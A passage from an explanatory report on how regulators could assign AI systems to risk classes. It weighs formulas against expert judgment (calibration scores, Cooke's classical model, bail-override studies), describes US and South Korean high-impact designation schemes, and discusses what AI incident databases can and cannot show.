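A's total is 10 × 0.64 for the systems with an incident plus 40 × 0.04 for the rest, which is 8, and 8 divided by 50 is 0.16. A is perfectly calibrated but useless for classification, because every system gets the same number. If a regulator put systems with a probability above 30% in the high-risk class, A's forecasts would put none there. B is also perfectly calibrated but would put 10 systems in the class, including 6 of the 10 that went on to have an incident. C sorts the systems exactly as B does but claims to be certain, and this overconfidence cancels the entire gain in score from sorting them well.

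These scores distinguish calibrated experts from merely eminent ones. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, complain that pundits and high-level committees ask the public to trust their credentials instead of showing a record of accurate predictions. But a regulator may have to wait years for the outcomes needed to build such a record for AI incidents. In the meantime, it can make better use of its experts by changing how it asks for their judgments.

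### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates. It starts with a question that has a definite answer. "Is this hiring tool dangerous?" is too vague, because two people can agree about the tool and still answer differently. A better question is "If 100 employers use this tool for a year, at how many of them would an audit find that it marked down women?" Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise organisers to test the questions on one or two specialists first and to give the experts practice in expressing uncertainty as numbers.

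A common version, the Delphi method, then goes through these steps:

1. Each expert makes an estimate alone. Four experts might answer 5, 10, 12 and 40.
2. The organiser shares all the estimates and the reasons for them. The expert who said 40 may be the only one who noticed where the provider got its training data.
3. Each expert revises their estimate in the light of the others' reasons. The new answers might be 15, 20, 20 and 35.
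4. If the experts still disagree after one or more rounds, the organiser combines the answers mathematically. Here the average is 22.5.

The first step comes before any discussion because a forceful or senior member can pull a group toward their own view. The second step brings out facts that only one person knows, which may include the broken legs. Klein's "premortem" is another way to bring out such facts. Team members imagine their plan has already failed disastrously, take two minutes to write down why, and then read out their reasons in turn. A panel reviewing an AI system could do the same with an imagined accident.

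How the organiser combines the answers also matters. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes and which is far too narrow for a panel that disagrees so widely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which here spreads them over the span from 0 to 11. In a study they describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined probabilities was close to 200.

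### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method, now known as the classical model, for testing experts without waiting for the outcomes of interest. Public bodies have used it in work on nuclear safety and food-borne disease, and it helped guide decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995.

The experts answer test questions from their own field alongside the questions that matter. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For a panel on hiring tools, the test questions might ask for error rates from an audit due out next month. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below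 the high one.

The low and high values form a 90% range, so about one true answer in ten should fall outside it. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert answering 10 questions would have three or more true answers fall outside the range 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

The full calibration score also takes account of the middle value. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *M* is the number of test questions, *s* the share of true answers that fall in an interval and *p* the share that should, the mismatch is:

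*D* = 2*M* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a *D* at least this large by bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A second score, for information, measures how far the expert concentrates probability on a small part of the plausible range. An expert who spreads it evenly over the whole range scores 0. The weight given to expert *i* is:

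weight = (calibration × information for expert *i*) ÷ (the sum of calibration × information for all experts who pass the cutoff)

Experts whose calibration score is below the cutoff get a weight of zero. The next table uses a cutoff of 0.05 and shows three imaginary experts who each answer 10 test questions.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
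|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 2 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 48% |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0 |

Expert 3 gives the narrowest ranges and sounds the most knowledgeable, but 6 of the 10 true answers fall outside them. Even without a cutoff, this expert's weight would be less than 1%. Expert 2 scores lower on calibration than Expert 1 but gets nearly the same weight by being more precise.

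The gap between 0.83 and 0.39 is less meaningful than it looks. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same scores who gave identical ranges for all 10 questions. Their answers differed only in four middle values, where one expert happened to match the true answers exactly. That expert got the lower score because of how the method counts exact matches. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions in most cases and treat only large differences in calibration as informative.

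The test results are a strong argument against relying on seniority. Organisers choose panellists for their expertise, yet about three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed had a calibration score below 0.05, as did 73% of 322 experts in earlier studies. Combined panels did far better. Hanea and Nane looked at three ways of combining the experts in each of 74 studies, one with equal weights and two with performance weights, and only 6.7% of the combinations scored below 0.05.

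It is less clear whether the weights improve on a simple average. Cooke and colleagues set weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the panel on the rest. Measured by calibration times information, the weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, as its average calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). The benefit was much greater in studies where the best expert was well calibrated.

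Cooke invented both the method and the scores used to evaluate it, so it helps that the paper also reports how far the panel's middle estimate was from the truth, which the scores do not directly measure. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full probability distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

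Cooke and colleagues tested whether high scores on the test questions reflect more than luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a mix of different people's answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have been higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It was higher in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging uncertainty, and test questions can help to find them.

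This partly solves the problem Goldberg had with the psychologists, that only the real diagnoses showed who the best judge was. It works only if the test questions resemble the real ones, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another. An expert who can estimate an error rate may be no good at estimating how recruiters will behave. Colson and Cooke also pass on a warning that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour.

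### What averaging can and cannot do

A regulator without test questions can still average several experts' judgments, which reduces their noise but not any bias they share. With *n* independent experts, the expected squared error of the average is bias² + noise² ÷ *n*. For eight experts like those in the earlier comparison, with a bias of 1 and noise of 4, that is 1 + 16 ÷ 8 = 3. The rule that is always 3 points out has a squared error of 9.

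The eight must be independent for this to work. Experts who trained in the same place, read the same papers or rely on the same developer's test results will tend to make the same mistakes. If *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the formula becomes:

expected squared error = bias² + noise² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
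| 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, eight experts are less accurate than two independent ones, and no number of experts would do better than the rule. Adding more people with the same background soon stops helping. A second source of information, such as an independent test of the system, may help more than another ten reviewers of the developer's report.

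Strongly correlated errors may be unusual among experts. Cooke and colleagues cite research that found them in very few experts in the older studies. But in AI, a few developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, so outside experts may be less independent than their different employers suggest. Discussion can also make experts' errors more alike, which is another reason to collect their first estimates separately.

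### Broken legs that are not there

The usual reply to the broken-leg argument is that experts find too many exceptions. Grove and Meehl support this reply with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each sort 100 systems into harmful and harmless, and disagree about 20 of them. They are equally accurate on the 80 where they agree, and exactly one of them is right about each of the other 20. If the expert is less accurate overall, the expert must be wrong in most of the disagreements. Studies rarely find that experts are more accurate than formulas, so experts' departures from formulas cannot usually be improvements. *Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction* reaches the same conclusion from more recent research, reporting that accuracy consistently falls when clinicians are allowed to override a statistical prediction.

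Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this argument. An expert may disagree with a formula because the case is a real exception, or because the expert weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose the two disagree on 20 cases. Five are exceptions, and the expert is right on 4 of them. The other 15 disagreements come from inconsistency, and the expert is right on 5. Always following the formula would give 11 correct answers, against 9 for the expert, but a regulator that stopped the expert from acting on exceptions and changed nothing else would lose 4 correct answers and gain 1. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

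They also explain why the original example is so persuasive. Anyone can see a leg in a cast, and everyone knows it can change a person's plans for the evening. Most claimed exceptions are weaker on both counts. A reviewer who finds that a hiring tool was trained on the records of a firm that rarely hired women can easily confirm this and test whether it affects the rankings. A reviewer who thinks the provider's staff seem careless has no fact that can be easily confirmed and no known link to harm.

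Regulators can use calibration to tell good exceptions to a formula from bad ones. Recht quotes Meehl as saying that once a clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". A regulator could ask experts to state a probability each time they claim an exception, and later compare their Brier score on those cases with the formula's. The outcomes for AI systems might take years to arrive. Until then, the regulator would have to rely on test questions, which measure how well an expert judges uncertainty but not whether the expert can recognise a real exception.

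## The case for combining rules with judgment

A regulator has to use both a formula and experts to find out whether the experts' exceptions improve on the formula. Supporters of combining the two think it should use both anyway, giving each part of the task to whichever does it better. Both sides have already conceded some of this. Dawes, who favoured formulas, left experts to choose and record the factors, and Meehl accepted that someone has to notice exceptions such as the broken leg.

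There are four main ways to divide the work:

- **Rated inputs:** experts rate the features of a system, and a formula combines the ratings.
- **Default with override:** a rule assigns a class, and a person may change it if they give reasons.
- **Screening:** a rule picks out the systems that need attention, and experts examine only those.
- **Structured professional judgment:** experts work through a fixed checklist and then decide freely.

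### Expert ratings combined by a formula

The studies of biopsies and police bullets support this arrangement. In both, specialists judged each feature separately and a formula combined their judgments. An AI regulator could do the same with a scored questionnaire, as Canada does for its government's automated decision systems.

Some noise remains because people still rate the inputs. The agency described earlier rates a hiring tool on four questions and classifies it as high-risk if the total is at least 8. Suppose the correct total is 9, and the errors in an official's four ratings are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The total then has a standard deviation of 1.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the official's total will be below 8 about one time in five. If three officials rate the tool separately and the agency averages their totals, the average will be below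 8 about one time in thirteen.

The arrangement fails when no question on the form covers the decisive fact, such as the hiring tool's skewed training records. It also fails when an official decides on the class first and picks ratings that produce it. The sum will still be correct, and the file will look more objective than it is. An agency can make it harder to choose ratings this way by giving each question to a different official and not showing any of them the total.

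### Defaults that a person can override

A default lets a provider predict a system's likely class while still letting an official respond to unusual facts. Under the EU AI Act, Annex III systems are high-risk by default unless the Article 6(3) exception applies. The Act also presumes that general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of compute pose systemic risk. How well a default works depends on whether the decisions to override it are more accurate than the rule.

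Researchers have studied the combination of rules and judgment most closely in bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. The scores came from a points formula that the city had tested on its own defendants. The report recommended detention if the score for a new arrest was 6, as it was in about 16% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

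A judge might override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, which is not a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have had a rate of 15%, the judge's discretion added 3 percentage points to the rate.

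Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely decided which of them got a given case. Some judges released nearly everyone at or below a certain score, and their cases show roughly how often that group misbehaves. The researchers extrapolated the trend across judges to estimate the rate if a judge released the whole group. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. A regulator that wants to evaluate its own assessors should therefore assign files to them at random.

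On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, except that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm left out. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The better judges were more accurate than this model, and the weaker ones were less accurate.

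In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, becoming more likely to detain other defendants whose own risk was low. A panel classifying AI systems might similarly overrate the risk of one chatbot after a scandal over another.

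Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the researchers could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify which judges were good. Most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, even with an average of about 600 cases each. An official who classifies 30 AI systems a year would need 20 years to handle that many.

The study may be too harsh a test of expert overrides in AI regulation. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the rule didn't account for. A reviewer who can run tests on an AI system has better access to such facts. But the judges had one legally defined goal and an outcome that the courts recorded, and AI regulators usually have neither.

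Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees, and a 2021 study in which most departures by doctors from a heart-treatment guideline had no measurable justification. They also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. In child welfare, some researchers have found that caseworkers' overrides improve accuracy and may reduce racial disparities.

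A default can also fail because people defer to it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may find a bad outcome easier to defend after following it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

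A regulator can expect similar pressure on its own officials. If it makes overrides harder, by requiring longer written reasons or a second signature, it will probably prevent some good ones as well as bad ones. It could instead require the official to name a specific fact that the rule leaves out, so that a general feeling about the provider would not be enough.

### Screening before expert review

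Screening AI systems with a simple rule saves expert time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that the rule flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the harmless ones. Experts then review only 235 systems, 45 dangerous and 190 harmless. If they classify 90% of each group correctly, they catch about 40 of the dangerous systems and wrongly put 19 harmless ones in the high-risk class.

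The table compares this with using the rule or the experts alone. The last row uses a looser rule that flags 98% of the dangerous systems and 40% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Systems experts review | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems wrongly classed as high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0 | 45 | 190 |
| Experts alone | 1,000 | 45 | 95 |
| Rule, then experts | 235 | about 40 | 19 |
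| Looser rule, then experts | 429 | about 44 | 38 |

Screening catches fewer dangerous systems than either method alone, because the rules and the experts must both flag a system, but it also wrongly flags far fewer harmless ones. Compared with having experts review everything, the stricter screen misses 4 or 5 more dangerous systems, wrongly flags 76 fewer harmless ones, and requires 765 fewer reviews. Leaving aside the savings in reviews, the stricter screen is better only if missing a dangerous system is less than about 17 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one.

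Better experts cannot make up for a poor screen. The experts never see the 5 dangerous systems that the rule misses, so even perfect experts would catch only 45. Those 5 are also likely to include the strangest systems, so screening tends to keep experts from seeing the cases where they could help most.

The regulator may not learn of these misses either, because it collects evidence only on the systems it reviews. It could send experts a random sample of the systems that the rule passed. But a sample of 100 of the 765 would have only about an even chance of including any of the 5 misses, and the experts would wrongly suspect about 10 of the harmless systems. Random checks can reveal that a screen misses many systems, but finding a few misses this way takes many expert reviews.

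### Structured professional judgment

Psychologists and psychiatrists who assess the risk of violence often use structured professional judgment, a compromise between a points formula and an unaided opinion. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* lists the steps in one widely used version. The assessor identifies which risk factors from a set list are present, gathers information, considers how relevant each factor is to this person, develops an account of the risk, plans how to manage it, and reports a summary judgment. The assessor usually rates the risk as "low", "moderate" or "high", and does not calculate that rating from a total score.

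According to *PROTOCOL: Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, the checklist keeps assessors from relying on irrelevant factors and from overlooking important ones, two faults of unaided judgment. Before discussing a hiring tool's risk class, a panel could similarly have to record where the training data came from, how error rates differ between groups and what recruiters do with the ranking.

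Critics object to the next step, where the assessor informally combines the factors into an overall judgment. In the older studies, formulas outperformed psychologists at this step. Two assessors who fill in identical checklists can still reach different conclusions.

Structured judgment seems to predict violence about as well as actuarial tools do, according to *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* (2026). The paper adds that clinicians who also treat patients tend to prefer it because the individual factors help them plan treatment. An AI regulator might value it for the same reason, since a provider can learn from a "high-risk" label which duties apply but not what is wrong with its product.

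The evidence for this tie is weaker than it sounds. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* (2012) reports that structured tools matched actuarial ones when researchers simply added up the checklist items. If so, much of the accuracy may come from the list of factors rather than the assessor's final judgment. In some studies the assessor's rating was more accurate than the sum, but there were too few comparisons for a firm conclusion.

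*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis, covering studies published up to November 2022, of how well these tools predict violence by people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. Staff in these hospitals use the tools routinely, despite uncertainty about the extent and quality of the evidence. Average results for each tool cannot fully settle which approach is better, because researchers may have tested different tools on different kinds of patients. A fair comparison requires the same assessors to score the same people using both approaches.

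### The US presumption of high impact

The US federal government uses a default with an override for its own AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, set out the scheme in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The memorandum defines a use of AI as high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal, among other safeguards.

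The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions about bail and parole, and federal hiring. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision and the justification for it.

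Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 that agencies designated high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one rebutted presumption for every four high-impact designations. The figures don't show how many of the 110 determinations were mistaken.

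Changes over time give some idea of how officials use their discretion. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies put in the riskier class in 2024, under the previous administration's definition, 175 stayed there and 32 moved down, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses moved up. In more than half of the downgrades, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

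This phrase leaves much to the official's judgment. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis, because it often informs a person who then decides. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would leave less room for disagreement but cover many more systems, including some with little influence.

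A default can weaken even if it stays on the list, as federal guidance on hiring shows. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind the AI's work before adopting it, that review becomes the justification for the decision. The office wanted to help agencies it considered overly cautious, and pointed out that a high-impact designation does not prohibit anyone from using a tool.

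Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, replied that summaries and recommendations about a candidate can strongly affect who gets a job even if an official makes the final decision. Whether the guidance is sound therefore depends on how thoroughly officials review the AI's work. Albright's results give reason for doubt, since the recommendations influenced bail judges even though the judges had full authority to decide.

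Agencies also differ widely in how often they apply the label. Using the same inventories, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 215 high-impact uses among 367 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but only 2 among 447 at the Department of Health and Human Services. The two departments do different work, so some of the gap may be justified. A noise audit like the insurance company's, with officials from both departments, would show how much of the gap comes from inconsistency.

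### South Korea's confirmation procedure

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list with a judgment about significance and lets companies ask the government whether their AI is "high-impact". The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains the procedure in *The Unfamiliar Name "High-Impact AI"* (2026), a Korean-language column. Before offering a product or service, a company must check whether its AI is high-impact. It first compares the use with ten areas in the Act, including healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loan decisions, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The area depends on how the AI is used, not on the company's industry, so a car-parts maker that screens applicants with AI is in the hiring area.

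If the use is in a listed area, the company then considers how serious, widespread and frequent the risk is, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much people actually intervene. An AI that corrects spelling in CVs and one that ranks applicants are both in the hiring area, but only the ranking tool comes close to deciding who is rejected. Lee advises companies to record their reasoning even when they conclude that the AI is not high-impact, because otherwise they can't prove they did the check.

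A company that remains unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the class by submitting a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The ministry generally takes 30 days and can extend the period once by another 30. It can also consult an expert committee, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

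The procedure works much like a screen operated by the company. The ministry's experts examine only the systems that companies choose to submit, which are likely to be the ones they find hard to classify. If a company is wrongly confident that its AI is not high-impact, the system will not reach the experts this way.

There seems to be no public count of the confirmations the ministry has issued. Jo (2026) reports in *Gaps in Interpretation Across the AI Basic Act* that a support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties. The desk gives advice but does not decide a system's class, so these enquiries cannot be counted as determinations.

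Companies still find the boundary unclear. Kim (2026) reports in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* that the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the law at an event in November for leaving it uncertain who owes which duties for which AI. The government is revising its guideline on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"No Room to Slow AI Down"* (2026). For at least the first year, the government will generally hold off on investigations and fines, although the duties already apply.

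The Korean test sets a stricter standard for human review than the US guidance on hiring does. Lee warns that if a manager just copies the AI's ranking, a person's name on the approval form is unlikely to keep the system out of the high-impact class. A process in which the manager can only press "approve" may even be evidence that the review was a formality. An official applying the test would have to find out what managers do with the rankings, for example by checking how often they depart from them.

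## Whether research on predicting people applies to AI systems

Most of the research behind both formulas and expert overrides concerns people, such as parolees, patients and defendants. But formulas have also been more accurate than bank loan officers at predicting which firms would fail, so the focus on people is not enough reason to dismiss the research. Its relevance to AI systems depends on whether classifying them is the same kind of problem.

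### Meehl's four conditions

According to Recht, Meehl's result depends on four conditions: the question has a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, future cases resemble past ones, and predictions are scored by their average performance.

Parole boards chose between release and refusal, and researchers later looked up whether each released man had violated parole. A risk classification for an AI system also has only three or four possible answers, but the outcome is whatever harm the system does, which could be an unfair rejection, a wrong diagnosis or a death. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorted AI incidents using a list of 24 risk types and found 22 of them among the 1,901 incidents it compared with company filings. A regulator can ask a narrower question, such as whether an audit within a year will find that a hiring tool marks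 down women, and Meehl's result could apply to that. It is harder to apply to "Is this tool high-risk?", because no later event settles the answer.

Much of the data on an AI system, including its use, number of users and test scores, is easy to put into machine-readable form. Written documents are also less of an obstacle than they were in 1954, since language models can now process them. Making sure that the formula and the expert have the same facts is harder. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention two medical studies in which doctors beat a formula, and in both the doctors had seen the patients themselves. A panel that can run its own tests on a hiring tool has a similar advantage over a four-question form. That advantage doesn't show that the panel is better at combining facts, because the agency could add the test result to the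 form.

The third condition is a serious problem for the newest systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines how insurers could cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It reports that the length of the tasks coding agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. At that rate, two-year-old loss records come from very different products, and the paper concludes that insurers cannot rely on past losses alone. The problem is probably smaller for a tool that does much the same job each year, such as one that sorts CVs.

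Average scores suit a regulator that expects many small harms better than one that fears a rare disaster. The Brier score gives every system equal weight, so it penalizes a forecaster no more for missing a system that causes a catastrophe than for missing an unfair CV filter. The regulator could weight the systems by severity, but then the whole score might depend on a single event. Insurers face the same difficulty. Trout and colleagues explain that selling more policies no longer spreads the risk when one loss can be larger than all the others together.

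### The missing outcome record

In 1977 and 1978, interviewers for Pennsylvania's parole board rated prisoners on their risk of future crime. A year after release, about a quarter of the parolees had failed by the board's standards. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail; the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula that used the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which Dawes and colleagues call very modest. Researchers could calculate these figures only because the board kept track of the people it released.

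To make the same comparison for AI, a regulator would need to know each system's features when it was classified, how many people it affected and what harm it did. Few systems have a known harm rate. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a duty to combine those reports or publish them. Reports about high-risk systems would also reveal little about the dangerous systems that providers had wrongly put in a lower class.

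Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because the legal duties attached to a class change the outcome. Suppose 100 high-risk systems would each have a 20% chance of a serious incident without legal duties, and the duties cut this to 10%. Another 100 systems, in a lower class with no duties, each have a 12% chance. The record would show about 10 incidents in the high-risk class and 12 in the lower one. An actuary who fitted a formula to these results without allowing for the duties would wrongly conclude that the features of the high-risk systems made them safer.

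Dawes and colleagues discuss this problem in a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, where staff may have prevented some of the violence they predicted. They don't accept it as a general explanation for the success of formulas, because critics have to invent a new explanation for each study. That reply is reasonable when well over a hundred studies have similar results, but AI regulators have no such body of studies. The EU's transition may allow a partial check. Systems already on the market will mostly stay exempt until their providers redesign them, so authorities could compare them with newer systems, though the two groups will differ in more than their legal duties.

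The worst harms may never have happened. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon. A statistician who counts only observed events would put the probability at zero. A Bayesian statistician, who starts with an estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives, would put it above zero, but with no events to learn from, the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Even if 300 independent systems each ran for a year without a disaster, the yearly probability for each could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

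People have sometimes estimated such probabilities well from very little data. Nuclear insurers once expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000. A later study, which Trout and colleagues cite, found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But the two informed groups differed by a factor of 50, and there was too little experience at the time to show which was right. There is also less time to learn about any one AI design. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, deployment and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

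### What incident databases count

The closest thing to a public record of outcomes is a database of AI incidents. In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to collect and label news reports, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet caused any. The entries for 10 November included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years.

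Allmendinger and colleagues screened out the hazards, merged duplicate reports and added two manually curated databases. The resulting dataset has 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and 6 September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD's monitor.

The AI Incident Database, one of the hand-curated sources, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1,618. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database's editor explains that many of the new entries concern Kosovo because fake election videos there prompted a search through older local news. The editor warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

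These databases count incidents but not the systems or uses that produced them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, samples public disclosures, which seldom mention safeguards that worked. It gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it had. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that databases favour sudden and alarming events. They probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

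Mengesha and colleagues show how much the number of uses matters. They estimated how often people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
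| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for this uncertainty, the researchers put the chance that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen at about 59%. They found the evidence on cyberattacks and deepfake scams too weak to identify a trend.

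A broader estimate supports the same conclusion. From 2023 to 2025, one index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5 times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI insurance firm that produced the index, consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also find that the worst individual losses seem to be growing, which a regulator would miss by looking only at the incident rate. Their examples range from a refund policy invented by an AI system in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

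Incident counts cannot show whether the EU AI Act draws its risk classes in the right place, because nobody knows how many systems are in each class. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of reported incidents in the high-risk class, 3% in the banned class and 62% in neither. Whether the 62% suggests that the high-risk class misses most of the harm depends on how common high-risk systems are. If they were 5% of all systems in use and the rest were in lower classes, they would have nearly 11 times as many incidents per system as the others. If they were half of all systems, they would have only a little over half as many per system.

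### "Probability", "severity" and "combination"

Better records would not settle every classification, because assigning a risk class is partly a value judgment. The EU Act defines risk using three main terms, "probability", "severity" and their "combination", and Gasiola and colleagues show that each has several possible meanings.

The probability of harm depends on which event the assessor chooses. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and has a million conversations a year. The probability of harm is 0.0001% for a single conversation and about 63% for a year of use. The year seems the better choice for classification, since the legal duties apply to the whole system. But at 10 million conversations a year, the probability of at least one harm is above 99.99%, so it hardly distinguishes one popular system from another. The expected number of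 harms distinguishes them better, since it is 10 for 10 million conversations and 100 for 100 million.

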